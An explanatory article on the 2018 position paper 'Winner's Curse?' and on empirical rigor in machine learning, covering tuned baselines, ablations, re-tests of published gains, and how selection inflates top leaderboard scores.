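# "Winner's Curse?" by Sculley and colleagues (2018) and empirical rigor in machine learning

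## What the 2018 paper claimed and proposed

*Winner's Curse? On Pace, Progress, and Empirical Rigor* is a four-page position paper about how machine learning researchers run and report their experiments. D. Sculley, Jasper Snoek, Ali Rahimi and Alex Wiltschko, all of Google, wrote it and presented it in spring 2018 at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences. They argued that scores were improving much faster than the quality of the experiments behind them, and that this had begun to hold the field back.

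Machine learning programs learn from examples, so researchers split a collection of examples in two, train a program on one part and test it on the other. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes a benchmark as a competition in which builders may use the training part however they like and researchers rank the programs by their results on the test part.

Suppose a benchmark consists of 10,000 photographs of birds, and the score is the share that a program names correctly. The best existing program, the baseline, scores 90%. Researchers add an extra layer to the network and a new way of cropping the pictures, and report 92% in a new paper. Every such program has hyperparameters, settings that someone must choose before training, such as the learning rate (how large a correction the program makes at each step). The researchers tried two hundred combinations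 for their own program but copied the baseline's settings from an old paper. When a skeptic also tries two hundred combinations for the baseline, it reaches 91.5%, so three quarters of the reported gain came from hyperparameter tuning. She then runs an ablation study, removing the new components one at a time. The score drops to 91.5% without the cropping but stays at 92% without the extra layer, so the layer that gave the paper its title contributed nothing.

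### From alchemy to wins

In December 2017, before the paper appeared, Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, received a "test of time" award at NIPS, the conference now called NeurIPS. Rahimi used the award talk to compare machine learning with alchemy. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, he acknowledged that alchemists discovered metallurgy and glass-making, but said they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He complained that researchers did not understand why their methods worked, which worried him because the methods were moving into health care and civic debate.

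Within days he and Recht had to explain what they meant by "rigor". In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) they wrote that better experiments were the most important part of it, ahead of more mathematical theory. They regretted that "empiricism" had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until they work, and they wanted controlled experiments that explain one mystery at a time, as in experimental physics. They also corrected an example from the talk, in which a small change in how a computer rounded numbers had ruined a training run. A colleague found that the change had rounded one setting of Adam, a standard training algorithm, from 0.999 up to 1, which made the program divide by zero. They conceded that this was an ordinary software bug rather than a mystery of deep learning.

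"Winner's Curse?" follows the addendum more than the talk. Most listeners heard the talk as a complaint about poor understanding. Sculley and his co-authors complained about poor experiments, which is a narrower problem and easier to act on. A conference can ask, for example, whether authors tuned their baselines.

Sculley and colleagues argued that to get into a good conference, a new method usually has to produce a win, meaning that it beats earlier methods on some task or benchmark. A win shows that one program scored higher than another, but not why. "The goal of science is not wins, but knowledge", they wrote. They pointed to recent work in five areas where researchers had re-examined earlier methods and found that tuning or ablation changed the conclusions: neural language models, machine translation, generative adversarial networks (pairs of networks that learn to produce realistic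 images), deep reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and Bayesian methods for bandit problems (choosing among options while still learning how much reward each one gives). They concluded that progress had been fast, but slower than it could have been.

That last step is the weakest. Sculley and colleagues wrote only that rigor "may not have" kept pace, yet they stated without hedging that progress had slowed as a result. Five re-examinations can show that people credited the wrong component in each case, but not how much faster the field would have moved if everyone had checked first, because checking takes time too.

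### Four pressures

Why would capable people work this way? None of the four pressures that the authors blamed requires bad faith.

One problem, according to "Winner's Curse?", was that researchers had come to treat experiments as contests. In a contest, the work ends once a result reaches the target score. Experiments that would explain the result come afterwards, when they can only weaken the claim, since an ablation may show that the main idea contributed nothing. (Sculley has since defended more controlled contests in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025).) Unequal computing power makes the problem worse. Tuning means training the same program repeatedly, so a laboratory with a large cluster can get a winning result that a university group can neither match nor check.

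Authors and reviewers were also rushed. Authors feared that a rival would publish the same idea first, and there were too few experienced reviewers to keep up with submissions. In *Avoiding a Tragedy of the Commons in the Peer Review Process*, Sculley, Snoek and Wiltschko (2019) reported that submissions had grown in one year by 47% at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), by 50% at NeurIPS and by almost 100% at ICLR. Reviewing had been inconsistent even before this growth. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, two committees independently judged the same papers, and the second rejected almost 60% of those that the first had accepted.

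The paper's title comes from the fourth pressure. When many groups test ideas in parallel on one benchmark and only the best score gets published, that score is likely to reflect luck as well as merit.

### Five standards for experiments

"Winner's Curse?" first proposes five things that an experimental paper should contain. Two of them would have caught the problem with the birds. Researchers should tune every model they compare, including baselines, by systematic search and publish the tuning results. They should also run full ablations, testing each change from the baseline on its own and some changes in combination. Testing combinations matters because one component can compensate for the absence of another. If the extra layer and the new cropping both made up for badly centered birds, removing either one would barely hurt performance, and someone who saw only the results of removing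 one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was needed.

Sliced analysis means breaking the score down by category. Suppose 9,000 of the photographs show garden birds and 1,000 show owls, and the baseline gets 90% of each. A new program that gets 93% of the garden birds but only 83% of the owls scores 92% overall, so it beats the baseline even though it is worse at owls. The overall score alone doesn't reveal this. Sanity checks use data deliberately unlike the test set. If a program recognizes ducks on water but not on a lawn, it has probably learned to recognize water.

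The fifth standard is that every paper should report at least one negative result, meaning a case where the new method does no better than the old. "Winner's Curse?" appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no learning method beats another when averaged over all possible problems, and suggested that reviewers might reject a paper that showed only wins. The theorem is weak support for this standard, because all possible problems include a vast number that nobody will ever face. A plainer reason is that users need to know where a method stops helping. This is also the easiest of the five standards to meet without telling readers anything useful, since a paper can report a failure that no one would care about.

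Tuning is the most expensive of the paper's proposals, and requiring it is in tension with the complaint about unequal computing power. Poorer laboratories often cannot afford to tune every baseline thoroughly.

### Who would enforce them

Standards like these take up space in a paper and need someone to check them, so "Winner's Curse?" also proposed changes for conferences and journals. Researchers would keep time-stamped notes of their experiments, like a chemist's laboratory notebook. In the bird example, such notes would have shown the two hundred tries on one side and none on the other. Authors could get extra pages for ablations by reviewing more papers. Contribution statements would record who did what, giving some credit to the person who ran the careful experiments. The paper also called for better reviewing software and new venues for work other than wins.

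Sculley and two of the three co-authors developed the ideas about reviewing further in the 2019 paper. They had read hundreds of old NeurIPS and ICLR reviews looking for models to put in a reviewer guide, and had trouble finding even single reviews that were good throughout. They proposed a seven-point checklist, which includes whether the reviewer verified the baselines and evaluated statistical significance. They also proposed paying $1,000 for each review that met the standard, based on four hours of an expert's time at $250 an hour. This would cost about $15 million for a conference the size of NeurIPS 2018. They suggested that the money might come from higher registration fees for people from industry, or from a submission fee that authors could meet by reviewing papers instead of paying.

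Conferences have been slow to adopt most of these proposals. A workshop at NeurIPS 2018, *Critiquing and Correcting Trends in Machine Learning*, invited negative results, including failures of approaches that had seemed likely to work. But a one-day workshop carries far less prestige than the main program, and seven years after the Google paper, the position paper *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track* (2025) was still arguing for an official track for work that challenges earlier results. Conferences have done somewhat more with the idea that authors should review in return for submitting papers. More of them now require authors to review, and *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) proposes "OpenReview Points" that researchers would earn by reviewing and spend across the major conferences.

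### How people received it

Matthew Hutson's article in *Science* about the ICLR meeting brought the paper to the public and presented it as a sequel to the alchemy talk. Rahimi told Hutson that many researchers felt they were "operating on alien technology". Quartz's *Google’s engineers say that “magic spells” are ruining AI research* repeated the quotation but also gave a fair account of the paper, including most of the proposed standards. It also cited Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind, Google's sister company, who had told *Science* that a paper is more likely to appear if its algorithm beats a benchmark than if it explains how the software works. Live Science's report, *Google AI Expert*, was less accurate. It conflated the 2017 talk with the 2018 paper and said Rahimi had shown that many algorithms work better without their added features, whereas Quartz had mentioned only one such algorithm,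 a translation system.

In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2019), Jimmy Lin, who works on search engines, called the paper widely discussed and suggested calling what it described "leaderboard chasing". He meant the term literally, because public leaderboards in vision and language research ranked entries to the fifth decimal place.

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, July 2018) was the fullest companion piece. It listed four bad habits among authors, who presented speculation as explanation, failed to identify where their gains came from, used mathematics to impress, and chose words that promised too much, such as "reading comprehension" for scoring well on one dataset. Sculley and colleagues had made the second criticism, and Lipton and Steinhardt cited their paper on that point. They put less emphasis on ablation, however,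 because they thought it was neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method and that studying a program's errors can teach as much. They suggested that reviewers rank a paper with one simple idea that works and two negative results above a paper that gets the same improvement by combining three ideas without separating their effects.

Lipton and Steinhardt also cited a 2009 study by Armstrong and his co-authors, which found that research on search engines kept comparing new methods with the same weak baselines and had produced a long series of improvements that did not accumulate. This complicates the account in "Winner's Curse?" because the study predates the deep learning boom. The pace of the boom may have aggravated the habit, but it can't be the whole cause.

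### LeCun's defense of engineering

The best-known rebuttal predates the paper. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, responded to Rahimi's alchemy talk the day after it was given. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he wrote that the comparison was insulting, and wrong because engineering nearly always comes before theory. The telescope preceded optics, and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. He likened scolding engineers for this to criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot, who later worked out the theory of heat engines. He also thought the scolding did harm, because the field had dropped neural networks for over a decade in favor of methods it could prove things about, even though neural networks had worked in practice for years without any mathematical guarantee of success.

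LeCun's argument is a good answer to a demand for theory, but Rahimi immediately said he was not making one. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he wrote, "I don't think the problem is one of theory". He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let newcomers learn what the experts knew. LeCun's argument has even less force against the 2018 paper. Watt did not need thermodynamics to find out which part of an engine saved coal. He could change one part and measure the result, and an ablation study is the same kind of test. LeCun later partly conceded the point. In his abstract for *Deep Learning* (2019), an Institute for Advanced Study meeting on the controversy, he called empiricism "a perfectly legitimate method of investigation, albeit an inefficient one", though the remedy he had in mind was still theory.

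One objection that does apply to the paper came from readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's drafts, who suggested that a field that publishes quickly and carelessly may still learn faster overall than one that checks everything. Their example was the 2012 paper on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, which set off the deep learning boom. It combined several techniques without ablations, and some of them later proved unnecessary. But the result was so large, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for the ablations would probably not have been worth it. Lipton and Steinhardt accepted the point for cases like that one, but answered that the checks usually take only a few extra days. They added that they would rather see an idea published in breach of their rules than not published at all. "Winner's Curse?" takes a harder line, telling reviewers they may reject a paper for containing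 only wins.

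## Whether tuned baselines and ablations bear the complaint out

The evidence in "Winner's Curse?" consists of five papers, none more than a year old at the time. Four of them take methods that researchers had already ranked and compare them again under equal conditions, as the skeptic did with the bird classifier. The fifth, an odd choice of evidence, introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models.

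### Four re-tests

The clearest result comes from language modeling, where a program learns to predict the next word of a text. Programs are scored by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the program is choosing among, so lower is better. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared the LSTM, a design from 1997, with two designs from 2016: the recurrent highway network, and a network that an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates. The newer designs had better published scores on the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text. A large LSTM had scored 78.4 in 2014 and later versions had reached 69.0, compared with 65.4 for the highway network and 62.4 for the searched one. Melis and colleagues gave all three designs the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside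 a network) and used an automatic tuner to choose the settings, which took about 1,500 trials for one LSTM. The LSTM then scored 58.3, the searched network 59.7 and the highway network 62.2. Retraining a model from a different random start changed its score by only about 0.4, so chance is unlikely to explain the new order.

This LSTM had two recent additions to the old design. Variational dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them, and one shared table of word representations replaced the two used in earlier models. Without the dropout the score worsened to 64.5, and without the shared table it worsened to 63.2. So the improvement from 78.4 to 58.3 was real, but researchers had credited new architectures with gains that the LSTM could match. Melis and colleagues suspected that the inventors of the highway network had tuned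 it harder than anyone had tuned the LSTM, and called such uneven tuning "nearly unavoidable during model development".

In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) did the same for generative adversarial networks, using the equivalent of almost seven years of computing on a single graphics chip. They tried 100 random settings for each of seven variants on four sets of images, then retrained each variant 50 times with its best settings. Their score measured how much the generated pictures differed statistically from real ones, so again lower was better. They concluded that most variants reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that none consistently beat the stronger of the two versions in the original 2014 paper.

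Their own results show larger differences between methods than that suggests. On photographs of faces, the scores, where lower is better, ran from 30.0 for a recent variant to 65.6 for one of the 2014 originals, a far larger gap than the variation between reruns. The Wasserstein GAN, a newer variant, had a better average than the stronger original on all four sets, though only slightly better on one of them. Their point about budgets is more convincing. A worse method can beat a better one if it is tuned over more settings, so a best score means little unless the paper also reports how many settings were tried.

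In deep reinforcement learning, the main problem was noise. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used a standard algorithm called TRPO to teach a simulated animal, HalfCheetah, to run. They trained it ten times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a run. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the group averages differed so much that by the usual statistical test they would count as two different algorithms (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways, and some splits will show large differences by chance, so the p-value may overstate the problem. But some published papers averaged fewer than five runs, or reported only the best few.

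The choice of software mattered even more. Three public implementations of TRPO, run with the same settings, scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. The size of a new algorithm's apparent improvement could therefore depend on which implementation a researcher used as the baseline. Henderson and colleagues showed that the published comparisons were often not enough to tell whether newer algorithms were better than older ones, but they did not show that the newer ones were no better.

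The last of the four, *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* by Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), shares an author, Jasper Snoek, with "Winner's Curse?". It concerns bandit problems, such as choosing which articles to show a reader, where a program must estimate its uncertainty to explore sensibly. The paper compared neural networks that approximate this uncertainty with plain linear models that can calculate it exactly. A linear method had the best average rank, 13.9, and random choice had the worst, 51. Bayes by Backprop, a well-known neural method, ranked between 34 and 40 depending on its settings, apparently because the program had to act before its uncertainty estimates had finished training.

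But simple methods did not perform best everywhere. On one dataset, the top-ranked linear method lost about fourteen times as much reward as the best competitor, a hybrid that applies the linear calculation to features learned by a neural network. Riquelme and colleagues concluded that no single algorithm was best on every problem.

### The Transformer was itself a win

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented a new network, the Transformer, rather than re-testing older methods. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 28.4 on a standard English-to-German benchmark, more than two points above the previous best. This is the kind of win that "Winner's Curse?" complained about. Its value as evidence presumably lies in what the design leaves out. Earlier systems mostly processed a sentence one word at a time with a recurrent network,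 and added attention, which lets the program draw on any word in the sentence. The Transformer dropped the recurrence and kept the attention, so the paper resembles a large ablation study.

But it also changed much else. In April 2018 another Google team, which included two of the Transformer's inventors, pointed out that new designs usually come with training techniques that would also help older ones. In *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018), the team gave a recurrent network the newer techniques, some of them borrowed from the Transformer. The network scored 28.49, against 27.94 for the Transformer in the same set-up and 24.67 for an earlier recurrent system. It was also slightly ahead on English to French, 41.00 to 40.73. Dropping recurrence was therefore not necessary for the higher score.

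This result was a poor guide to the Transformer's future. The improved recurrent network trained for 40 hours on 32 chips and the Transformer for 48 hours on 16, so the recurrent network used two-thirds more computing. A recurrent network has to work through a sentence in order, whereas a Transformer can process all the words of a training sentence at once. This advantage grew more important as models got bigger, and Transformers soon displaced recurrent networks in most language work. The comparison by Chen and colleagues was sound, but its headline scores measured translation quality at one model size, and the Transformer mattered mainly because people could scale it up efficiently.

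### Ten years of document search

Search research is a good test of the complaint because many groups reported results on the same collection of news articles, Robust04, for well over a decade. The usual measure is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a program ranks relevant documents nearer the top of its list.

In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, Lin tested the complaint from "Winner's Curse?" on an unnamed new neural method from a leading search conference. In its original paper, the method scored 0.2971, against 0.2499 for a simple word-matching method and 0.2865 for that same word-matching method with query expansion. Query expansion is an old technique that runs a search once, adds informative words from the top results to the query, and searches again. Lin combined it with BM25, a different standard word-matching formula, tuned all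 the settings together and got 0.2973.

The comparison had not been careless, since Lin's tuned version of the paper's simple baseline scored 0.2496, practically the same as the original, and the paper had also included query expansion. It had left out only the strongest combination of older methods, and adding that made most of the gain disappear. Lin had no access to the original output, so he could not test whether any remaining difference was significant, and the neural method stayed slightly ahead on a second measure, the share of relevant documents among the first twenty. In his other example, a paper that called its baselines "very strong" had reported 0.272 for its best neural model, well below the 0.2956 to 0.2991 that Lin got from tuned query expansion, although that paper's main experiments used another collection.

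Two hand-picked papers are weak evidence about a whole field, as Lin acknowledged. In *Critically Examining the “Neural Hype”* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019), he and his collaborators found 109 papers with usable scores on Robust04. In 36 of them (33%), the baseline was worse than the median entry in the 2004 competition for which the collection was made. In 65 (60%), even the best result was worse than query expansion with its default settings. Only six papers beat the top entry from 2004, and the highest score dated from 2009. Some of the papers were about speed or theory and did not aim to improve the rankings, but the scores showed no upward trend over more than a decade.

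### Why gains may not add up

Improvements over a weak baseline often don't add up when combined in a stronger system, because they exploit the same clue. Suppose that 100 documents are relevant to a search for "car repair" and that simple word matching finds 50 of them. Query expansion adds the word "automobile" and finds 20 more. A neural method that recognizes similar meanings also finds 20 more, but 15 of them are the same documents. Each inventor can honestly report a gain of 20, yet a system that uses both methods gains only 25. A field can therefore publish dozens of such improvements and make little progress. Lin also cited follow-up work in which a technique that helped a weak baseline harmed a strong one.

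Yang and colleagues tested this by adding five neural models, one at a time, to tuned query expansion. Only one, DRMM, made a statistically significant difference, raising average precision from 0.3033 to 0.3152. That gain was about half the one its inventors had reported over a weaker baseline, from 0.255 to 0.279. Of the other four, two raised the score negligibly and two lowered it slightly.

The test was limited because the models learned from relevance judgments for only 249 queries, which may be too few for methods that try to match meanings, and because Yang and colleagues used one software package's versions of all five models. Gains also sometimes add up, as they did after better tuning in an earlier study the team cited on making search results more varied. Researchers therefore have to test case by case whether a gain carries over to a strong system, and when a paper uses a weak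 baseline, other researchers have to do that testing.

### Lin's recantation

Lin's skepticism lasted a year. In December 2019, the journal that had carried his first essay published his recantation, *The neural hype, justified!* Many of the papers he cited concerned BERT, a Transformer that Google had pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text. Researchers could adapt it to search with far fewer examples than a network trained from scratch needs. Results had begun to improve while Yang and colleagues were finishing their study, which mentioned a new BERT-based system that scored 0.538 on another measure of ranking quality. Their own best combination scored 0.472 on that measure.

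Lin's criticism of the earlier papers still holds after his recantation. What BERT could do a year later doesn't change the fact that a score of 0.2971 only matched a well-tuned older method. His mistake was to let weak results from the neural methods of 2018 count so heavily against neural search in general. He had given a reason for caution in his first essay, where he accepted that a new approach can be worth exploring before it beats the old ones, and recalled that an earlier family of search methods had started that way in the 1990s.

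### Re-tests since 2024

Weak baselines have remained a problem since Sculley and his co-authors wrote. Researchers had claimed that newer optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), by Kaiyue Wen and colleagues, re-tested ten optimizers after carefully tuning each one. The best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

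Other re-tests concern reinforcement learning meant to make language models better at mathematics. Andreas Hochlehnert and colleagues, in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), found that scores depended heavily on random seeds, the wording of prompts and even the hardware. The 2024 AIME competition, a popular test, has only 30 problems, so one lucky answer raises the score by more than three percentage points. Under standard conditions, most of the reinforcement learning methods they examined brought modest gains, well below the published ones, while training on worked solutions held up better.

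*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), by Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and Ameya Prabhu, examines seven widely shared papers. Most of them reported a score for the model before training that was well below what others had measured for the same model. In several cases the trained model did worse than the untrained one when measured properly. This fault is simpler to fix than the one in the Penn Treebank case, because it requires only measuring the starting model correctly, not tuning an old method better.

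The highest rate of weak baselines comes from a neighboring field. Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim (2024) reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related physics. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) had compared against a weak one, such as a solver slowed by needlessly high accuracy. The figure covers only papers in that specialty that claimed success, so it should not be taken as an estimate for machine learning as a whole.

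### Wrong credit and slow progress

Whether these mistakes also slowed the field, as "Winner's Curse?" concluded, is harder to tell.

In language modeling, perplexity fell quickly while researchers were wrong about why. Some no doubt wasted months on highway networks. But the check that exposed the error took thousands of training runs, which few groups had the resources for, and Transformers soon made the comparison obsolete.

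The strongest evidence of a slowdown comes from document search. Scores stayed flat for years, and Lin's check required only free software and a search over a handful of settings. Even so, weak baselines may have hidden the standstill more than they caused it. University groups lacked the records of users' clicks that search companies could train on, and pre-trained models like BERT did not yet exist. With better baselines, researchers would have known sooner that they were stuck, and some might have tried something else. It seems less likely that they would have found BERT, since it grew out of the Transformer, a design that became known for beating a translation benchmark.

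## Why the best of many scores overstates performance

Even if every laboratory tuned its baselines and ran its ablations, the top score on a benchmark would still tend to be too high. This effect is called the winner's curse, a term that comes from auctions. Suppose several companies are bidding for a patch of seabed that holds oil worth $10 million. Their estimates of its value may be right on average, but the company with the highest estimate makes the highest bid, so the winner has probably overestimated and will pay too much. In 1971 three engineers at Atlantic Richfield used this reasoning to explain why oil companies had earned so little from offshore leases.

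The same thing happens when researchers test many options and pick the best. MIT's *How to avoid a “winner’s curse” for social programs* (2024) gives the example of JOBSTART, a job-training program tested in 13 American cities in the 1980s. It did little in 12 of them, but in San Jose it raised workers' earnings by about $6,500 a year. The Department of Labor then tried it in 12 more cities and could not repeat the result. In *Inference on Winners*, the economists Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey show that the usual estimate for a best performer is biased and that its usual confidence interval is unreliable.

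Sculley and his co-authors put "winner's curse" in their title but never defined it. They argued that when groups working in parallel make enough attempts, some will succeed by chance, even if every group is careful. The winner's curse goes further, because the winner's score is likely to be too high even when the winner really is the best.

Other faults can also make a result look too good. A weak baseline exaggerates a new method's lead, though the method's own score may be accurate. Overfitting to a reused test set happens when builders keep adjusting a model in response to its test scores until it fits those particular questions. Contamination means that the test questions or answers were in the training data. The winner's curse can occur without any of these faults. If ten independent groups each built a model and tested it once on questions nobody had seen, the best of the ten scores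 would still tend to be too high. Keeping a test secret therefore helps prevent contamination but not the winner's curse. When a model does worse on new questions, the drop alone doesn't show which of these problems caused it.

### How large the inflation is

A benchmark's tasks are a sample from a much larger supply of similar tasks. A model's true score is the share of the whole supply it would solve, and its score on the sample will be somewhat higher or lower by luck. If the true score is 75% and the benchmark has 500 tasks, the standard error (the typical size of this difference) is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or 1.94 percentage points. For a single model, these differences would average to zero over many such samples.

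Now suppose that ten equally good models take the test and everyone looks at the best score. Part of each model's luck is common to all ten, because an easy batch of tasks raises every score. Common luck can't decide who wins, and it too averages out to zero. The winner is the model with the most luck of its own. If the scores of any two models have a correlation of ρ, common luck accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance and each model's own luck for the remaining 1 − ρ. The typical size of a model's own luck is therefore the standard error times √(1 − ρ). For k models with roughly normal scores, this gives

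expected inflation = standard error × √(1 − ρ) × e(k)

where e(k) is the average value of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten draws it is 1.54. If the scores are independent, the inflation is 1.94 × 1.54, or about 3.0 points, so the best of ten 75% models will score about 78%. In practice models tend to fail on the same hard tasks. With a correlation of 0.75 the inflation falls by half, to 1.5 points.

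The inflation grows slowly with the number of models. If the scores are independent, it is 1.1 points for two models and 4.9 for a hundred. A longer test reduces it, but halving it takes four times as many tasks.

The formula assumes that all the models are equally good. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) uses the same case to show that the bias comes from selection alone, since no model has a real advantage. The bias shrinks when the models differ in ability. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) worked through an example with two models and 500 tasks. When the true scores were 50.0% and 50.5%, the winner's score was about 1.25 points too high on average, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When the true scores were 50% and 60%, the winner's score was about 0.01 points too high on average. The winner's curse therefore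 matters most when several models are nearly tied at the top, and hardly at all when one is far ahead.

### Correcting a public leaderboard

Nobody knows the true scores on a real leaderboard, so Xu and colleagues estimated the inflation by resampling from a table of every model's result on every task. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, they drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again on those tasks alone. They then measured how far the new winner's score exceeded the same model's score on the full benchmark. They repeated this 5,000 times, averaged the excess and scaled it down to allow for the smaller sample. They drew fewer than 500 tasks because some of the gaps on the original leaderboard are due to luck, and a noisier sample lets near-tied models change places instead of treating those gaps as real.

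Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and on seven of them it exceeded one point. The smallest inflation was on a benchmark with 988 tasks, and the largest was on an instruction-following test with only 50, where the leader's score fell from 86.8% to 82.9%.

In February 2026, two of the 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified tied for first place with 79.2%. The correction lowered both scores to 78.3%, a reduction of 0.9 points, which is an average over the first two places. The estimate for first place alone was 1.12 points. The method put 13 systems in a leading group that the benchmark could not reliably separate. In the resampled rankings, each of the two leaders came first about 30% of the time, and the third-placed system came first 26% of the time.

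The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points, the estimated inflation in the scores of the early 2026 leaders. The comparison is rough, partly because it applies that estimate to records set up to a year earlier. Those earlier records were also winners' scores, so subtracting one from another cancels some of the inflation. The seven increases are best regarded as unproven rather than false.

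The correction holds up fairly well. When Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half, the average error was 2.4 points without the correction and 0.7 with it. Their theory assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population. This is doubtful for SWE-bench Verified, because its 500 problems come from only 12 software projects. Allowing for correlation between problems from the same project hardly changed the estimate for first place, but it cut the leading group from 13 systems to four. The theory also treats closely matched models as exactly tied, and the correction can subtract too much when the leader is well ahead. In the example with true scores of 50% and 60%, it subtracted 0.18 points when the real inflation was 0.01.

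The method also assumes a fixed set of models with known results, so it can't correct for models that were tested but never appeared on the leaderboard.

### Private variants

Hidden selection means testing several versions of a model privately and publishing only the best score. The best-known case concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants there in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models. Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025, and the researchers found no academic laboratory that had tested any. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

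Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so nobody outside knows how much Meta gained. They ran a small experiment and submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three.

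The operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and says that any company could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It estimates that choosing the best of 50 variants adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and argues that even this gain fades as new users vote on the released model. It also rejects a simulation by Singh and colleagues that suggested much larger gains, because they chose the spread of the variants' scores arbitrarily. That criticism seems fair. Their paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The simulated variants also differed in true quality, so part of the gain came from finding a better model rather than from luck.

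LMArena's reply about the identical copies is less convincing. It said that their confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. That is true, but a company that is allowed to publish the higher of two noisy ratings benefits from that noise. The intervals extended about 21 points either way. If they were ordinary 95% intervals, the formula above gives an expected gain of about six points from submitting the same model twice.

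The operators' strongest argument, about new votes, works only for a leaderboard that keeps collecting evidence. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. A benchmark with 500 fixed tasks gets no fresh votes, so a lucky score there remains inflated.

For fixed benchmarks, Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, asked how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand. They found that in 391 of 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the gap was too small relative to ordinary noise to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even before any correction for selection. The median gap was about a sixth of its standard error. Those 391 rankings aren't necessarily wrong. Adjacent models on a list of 395 are bound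 to have close scores, and few people need to know which of two neighbors in the middle of the list is better.

Hidden selection matters for the few leads large enough to pass the first test. The model in first place led by 2.61 standard errors, which would normally be convincing. Yang and Chen calculated that if it was the best of 27 private variants, the lead still counts as evidence only if every pair of variants has a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in their other estimates. Closely related variants have mostly the same luck, so choosing the best of them raises the score less. In 12 public model families, the lowest correlation within a family ranged from 0.57 to 0.79. The evidence for the top model therefore depends on how similar any unpublished variants were.

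Even with full access, the correlation is hard to estimate. For five versions of one small model, Yang and Chen estimated it at 0.46 when they resampled individual questions, and 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects in one of the two tests. The √(1 − ρ) term in the formula is 0.73 in the first case and 0.28 in the second.

### What experiment records can fix

Suppose two papers each report 78% on the 500-task benchmark. One group tested a single model. The other tested ten equally good models with independent scores and published only the best score, so its model's true score is probably nearer 75%. The papers may read the same, and no statistical method can tell them apart, because the correction depends on the nine scores the second group left out.

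This overstatement is the best argument for the time-stamped notes that Sculley and his co-authors wanted researchers to keep. The notes would show how many models a group tried and whether it had settled on them before seeing any scores. Yang and Chen similarly want leaderboards to ask for the number of candidates and a record of how the developer fixed the list before getting feedback from the benchmark. They add that the number alone doesn't show that the developer fixed the list in advance.

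Notes don't help when the attempts are spread over many groups. If twenty groups each try one idea once and only the lucky one publishes, its notes will show no failed attempts. Readers also need the other nineteen results. "Winner's Curse?" proposes that every paper include at least one negative result, but this doesn't supply them, because the groups whose ideas failed have no paper to report them in.

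A comparison in psychology suggests how many negative results go unreported. Some journals offer Registered Reports, which they agree to publish before the results are known. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Researchers may choose the format for their riskier ideas, which would explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. The same paper cites McGreivy and Hakim's review of machine learning work on fluid equations, in which 93% of 82 articles claimed to beat the standard methods.

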